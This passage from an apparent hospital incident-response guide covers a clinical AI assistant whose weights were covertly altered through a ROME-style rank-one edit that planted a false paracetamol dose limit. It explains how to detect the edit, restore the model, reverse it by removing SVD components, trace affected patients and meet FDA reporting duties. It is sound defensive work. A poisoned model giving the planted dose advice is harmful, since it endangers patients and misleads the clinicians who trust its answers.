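Someone should hash each copy and record who made it and when. One set of copies should go to a person outside the team that runs the server, because an insider may have made the edit.

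To copy a graphics processor's memory, the hospital needs a tool that it has prepared and tested beforehand. If it has none, it can at least hash the loaded weights. With confidential computing, software inside the protected machine has to export the weights.

A hospital that uses a hosted model can save only its own prompts, the answers, the times and the reported model version. It should write to the provider the same day and ask it to preserve everything else. The guide suggests that contracts require vendors to report a compromised model within 72 hours.

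### Finding where and when the change entered

The team compares the saved material with the vendor's signed copy, and the saved memory with the memory of a clean machine that has loaded the same file.

| What differs | Likely explanation | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt or retrieved documents | Someone changed the text around the model | Edit history of the prompt and documents |
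| The weights in memory, but not the file | Someone changed the weights after loading | Libraries, administrator logins, management controller |
| The file | Someone altered or replaced it on the server | File and deployment logs |
| Nothing | An ordinary error, or an edit in the vendor's own copy | Vendor's records, older versions, the base model |

In this case, the model file differs from the signed copy. Subtracting one from the other shows a rank-one change in one matrix, and comparing that change with the hospital's drug list suggests that it concerns paracetamol. The vendor has no record of such an update, so the team treats it as an unauthorised edit.

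The server hashes the loaded weights at 02:00 every night. The last correct hash is from June 1 and the first wrong one from June 2, but nobody had set up an alert. The edit could have happened just after the last correct check, so the period to investigate is the 21.5 days from 02:00 on June 1 until staff blocked access on June 22. To find out who made the change, the team can start with logins from the 24 hours between the two checks. The file's "last modified" date is weaker evidence because an intruder can alter it.

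A hospital without nightly hashes could hash its old backups. Hashing 90 backups of a 16-gigabyte model takes about 24 minutes at one gigabyte per second.

### Restoring and retesting

The team installs the signed copy on a rebuilt server with new passwords and keys, because the intruder may still have access to the old server. Restoring a backup made after the edit would bring the edit back. The Health Sector Coordinating Council calls for "secure, verifiable model backups". Verifiability matters most here, because the team needs to confirm that the copy it restores is unedited.

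The guide requires the hospital to fix the cause before the assistant returns to service, and to test the model against its original benchmarks and on data representative of the incident period. Because the edited model might well have passed the original benchmarks, the hospital should add its own high-risk dose questions and some of the questions clinicians asked in June.

### Undoing an edit without a clean copy

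Sometimes no clean copy is available, for example because the vendor has gone out of business. Youssef and colleagues developed a method that tries to recover the old answer from the edited matrix alone. It applies singular value decomposition to the edited matrix $W'$ and keeps all but the $k$ strongest components:

$$W'_{(k)} = \sum_{i>k}\sigma_i u_i v_i^T$$

Removing the strongest components from a model edited with ROME may restore the original answer. ROME makes the planted answer so prominent that much of the edit is in those components, while the original answer often survives in the rest. This method requires no training or knowledge of which fact changed. It was tested on 310 ROME edits in each of four models, with up to 15 components removed.

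| Model | Original answer returned, one component removed | Original answer returned, best result | Components removed for best result | Planted answer remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.10% | 94.52% | 11 | 1.29% |
| GPT-J | 32.26% | 80.00% | 14 | 2.26% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.48% | 80.00% | 15 | 6.45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.94% | 62.90% | 13 | 26.13% |

In GPT-J, about 18% of the answers after removing an edit at the best setting were neither the original nor the planted one. A hospital that used this method to remove a false limit of 8,000 milligrams could get a different false limit.

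The scores are also somewhat generous because they compare only the next token. In one example, Llama-3-8B originally continued a sentence about Tim Tebow with "for the New York Mets", and after reversal it continued with "for the New York Jets". Both begin with "for", so this would count as a match. A dose of 4,500 could also count as a match for 4,000 if the first digit is a separate token.

How many components to remove depends on the editing method. After MEND edits to GPT-J, removing one component restored the original answer in 71% of cases, but removing two did so in only 11%. For AlphaEdit edits to Llama-3-8B, the best result was 64%, which required removing 2,162 components from each edited matrix, more than half of them. An auditor who knows neither the editing method nor the original answer has no reliable way to choose how many to remove.

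The removed components also contain things the model learned in training, so removing them may change its answers about other drugs. Youssef and colleagues tested edited Llama-3-8B models on six general tests before and after reversal and found similar scores. This suggests that reversal did little further damage to general ability, at least for ROME edits. But they did not compare these scores with the unedited model's, and a few changed drug facts would hardly affect scores on general tests.

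Mao and colleagues are more pessimistic in EditRisk-Bench, concluding that weight edits are difficult to revert without the original model. They describe a reversal experiment only for false facts placed in the prompt, so their conclusion about weight edits is a judgement rather than a measurement. Youssef and colleagues' results show that this conclusion is too strong for recovering a single old answer after a ROME edit. It does hold for restoring the whole model, because the repaired matrix still differs from the original. Restoring every weight requires either the original values or an exact record of the edit.

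Restoring a signed copy, when one exists, is much better than reversing the edit. It removes any second edit that the team has not found, and a hash can confirm that the restoration worked. Reversal is more useful as evidence. If the model's answer returns to 4,000 milligrams after a few components are removed, the team has another reason to suspect tampering. A hospital without a clean copy should stay on its fallback until it has a different model that it can verify.

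### Finding the patients who received the wrong advice

The assistant's log for the 22 days contains about 44,000 answers. The percentages below are assumptions that a hospital would replace with its own figures.

| Records | Assumption | Number |
|---|---|---|
| All answers in the period | 2,000 a day for 22 days | 44,000 |
| Answers involving paracetamol | 3% of all answers | 1,320 |
| Answers about its dose or safety | 40% of those | 528 |
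| Answers that used the false limit | 60% of those | About 317 |

Software can do most of the first two reductions. A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each of the 528 answers would finish in about 18 hours. If the hospital had no hashes or backups and had installed the model 180 days earlier, it would have to search 360,000 records, and the pharmacist would need 144 hours to read about 4,320 answers.

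The search should cover both questions and answers, because a clinician may ask what to give for a fever without naming the drug. It should also include brand names, the name "acetaminophen" and combination products such as co-codamol.

A search for one drug will miss any effects of the edit on answers about other drugs. To find those, the team can run all 44,000 questions through the altered and clean copies on an isolated machine, with the original prompts and retrieved documents. At two seconds per answer, this takes about two days. A pharmacist then reviews the cases where the two copies give different advice.

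The hospital should also search its medication records for everyone who received more than 4,000 milligrams in any 24 hours since June 1. This search can find patients whose physician remembered the false limit and applied it without asking the model again. It will miss people who went home with bad advice, and patients with liver disease or low body weight, for whom even 4,000 milligrams may be too much. To find them, someone has to match the 317 answers to individual patient records and check what happened afterward.

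### Whom to tell, and by when

If the assistant is a medical device, US hospitals are legally required to report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, according to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. LegalFix's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?* reproduces the federal rule that sets the deadlines for hospitals, and a summary by RAPS gives the deadlines for manufacturers.

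| Event | Who must report | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death the device may have caused | Hospital | FDA and manufacturer | 10 work days |
| Serious injury | Hospital | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 work days |
| Death, serious injury or reportable malfunction | Manufacturer | FDA | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days for some urgent events |

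If the review finds on June 26 that a patient suffered liver failure after following the advice, the hospital has 10 work days from that date to report it. The hospital does not have to report a false dose that a pharmacist catches in time, because hospitals are not required to report malfunctions, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting*. Clinicians and patients can still report the error voluntarily through FDA's MedWatch programme.

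The hospital should call the manufacturer on the first day, even if the software is not legally a medical device, because other hospitals may be running the same altered file. CISA (2025) published a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about AI security incidents with the government and other organisations. If the intruder reached patient records, privacy laws may add duties. Hospitals outside the US have to follow their own national rules and deadlines.

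These device rules do not set a deadline for telling patients. On the same day, the hospital should contact anyone who may still be taking too much paracetamol, tell them what dose is safe and arrange a blood test where needed. It can contact other patients as soon as the review shows that the false limit may have affected their care.
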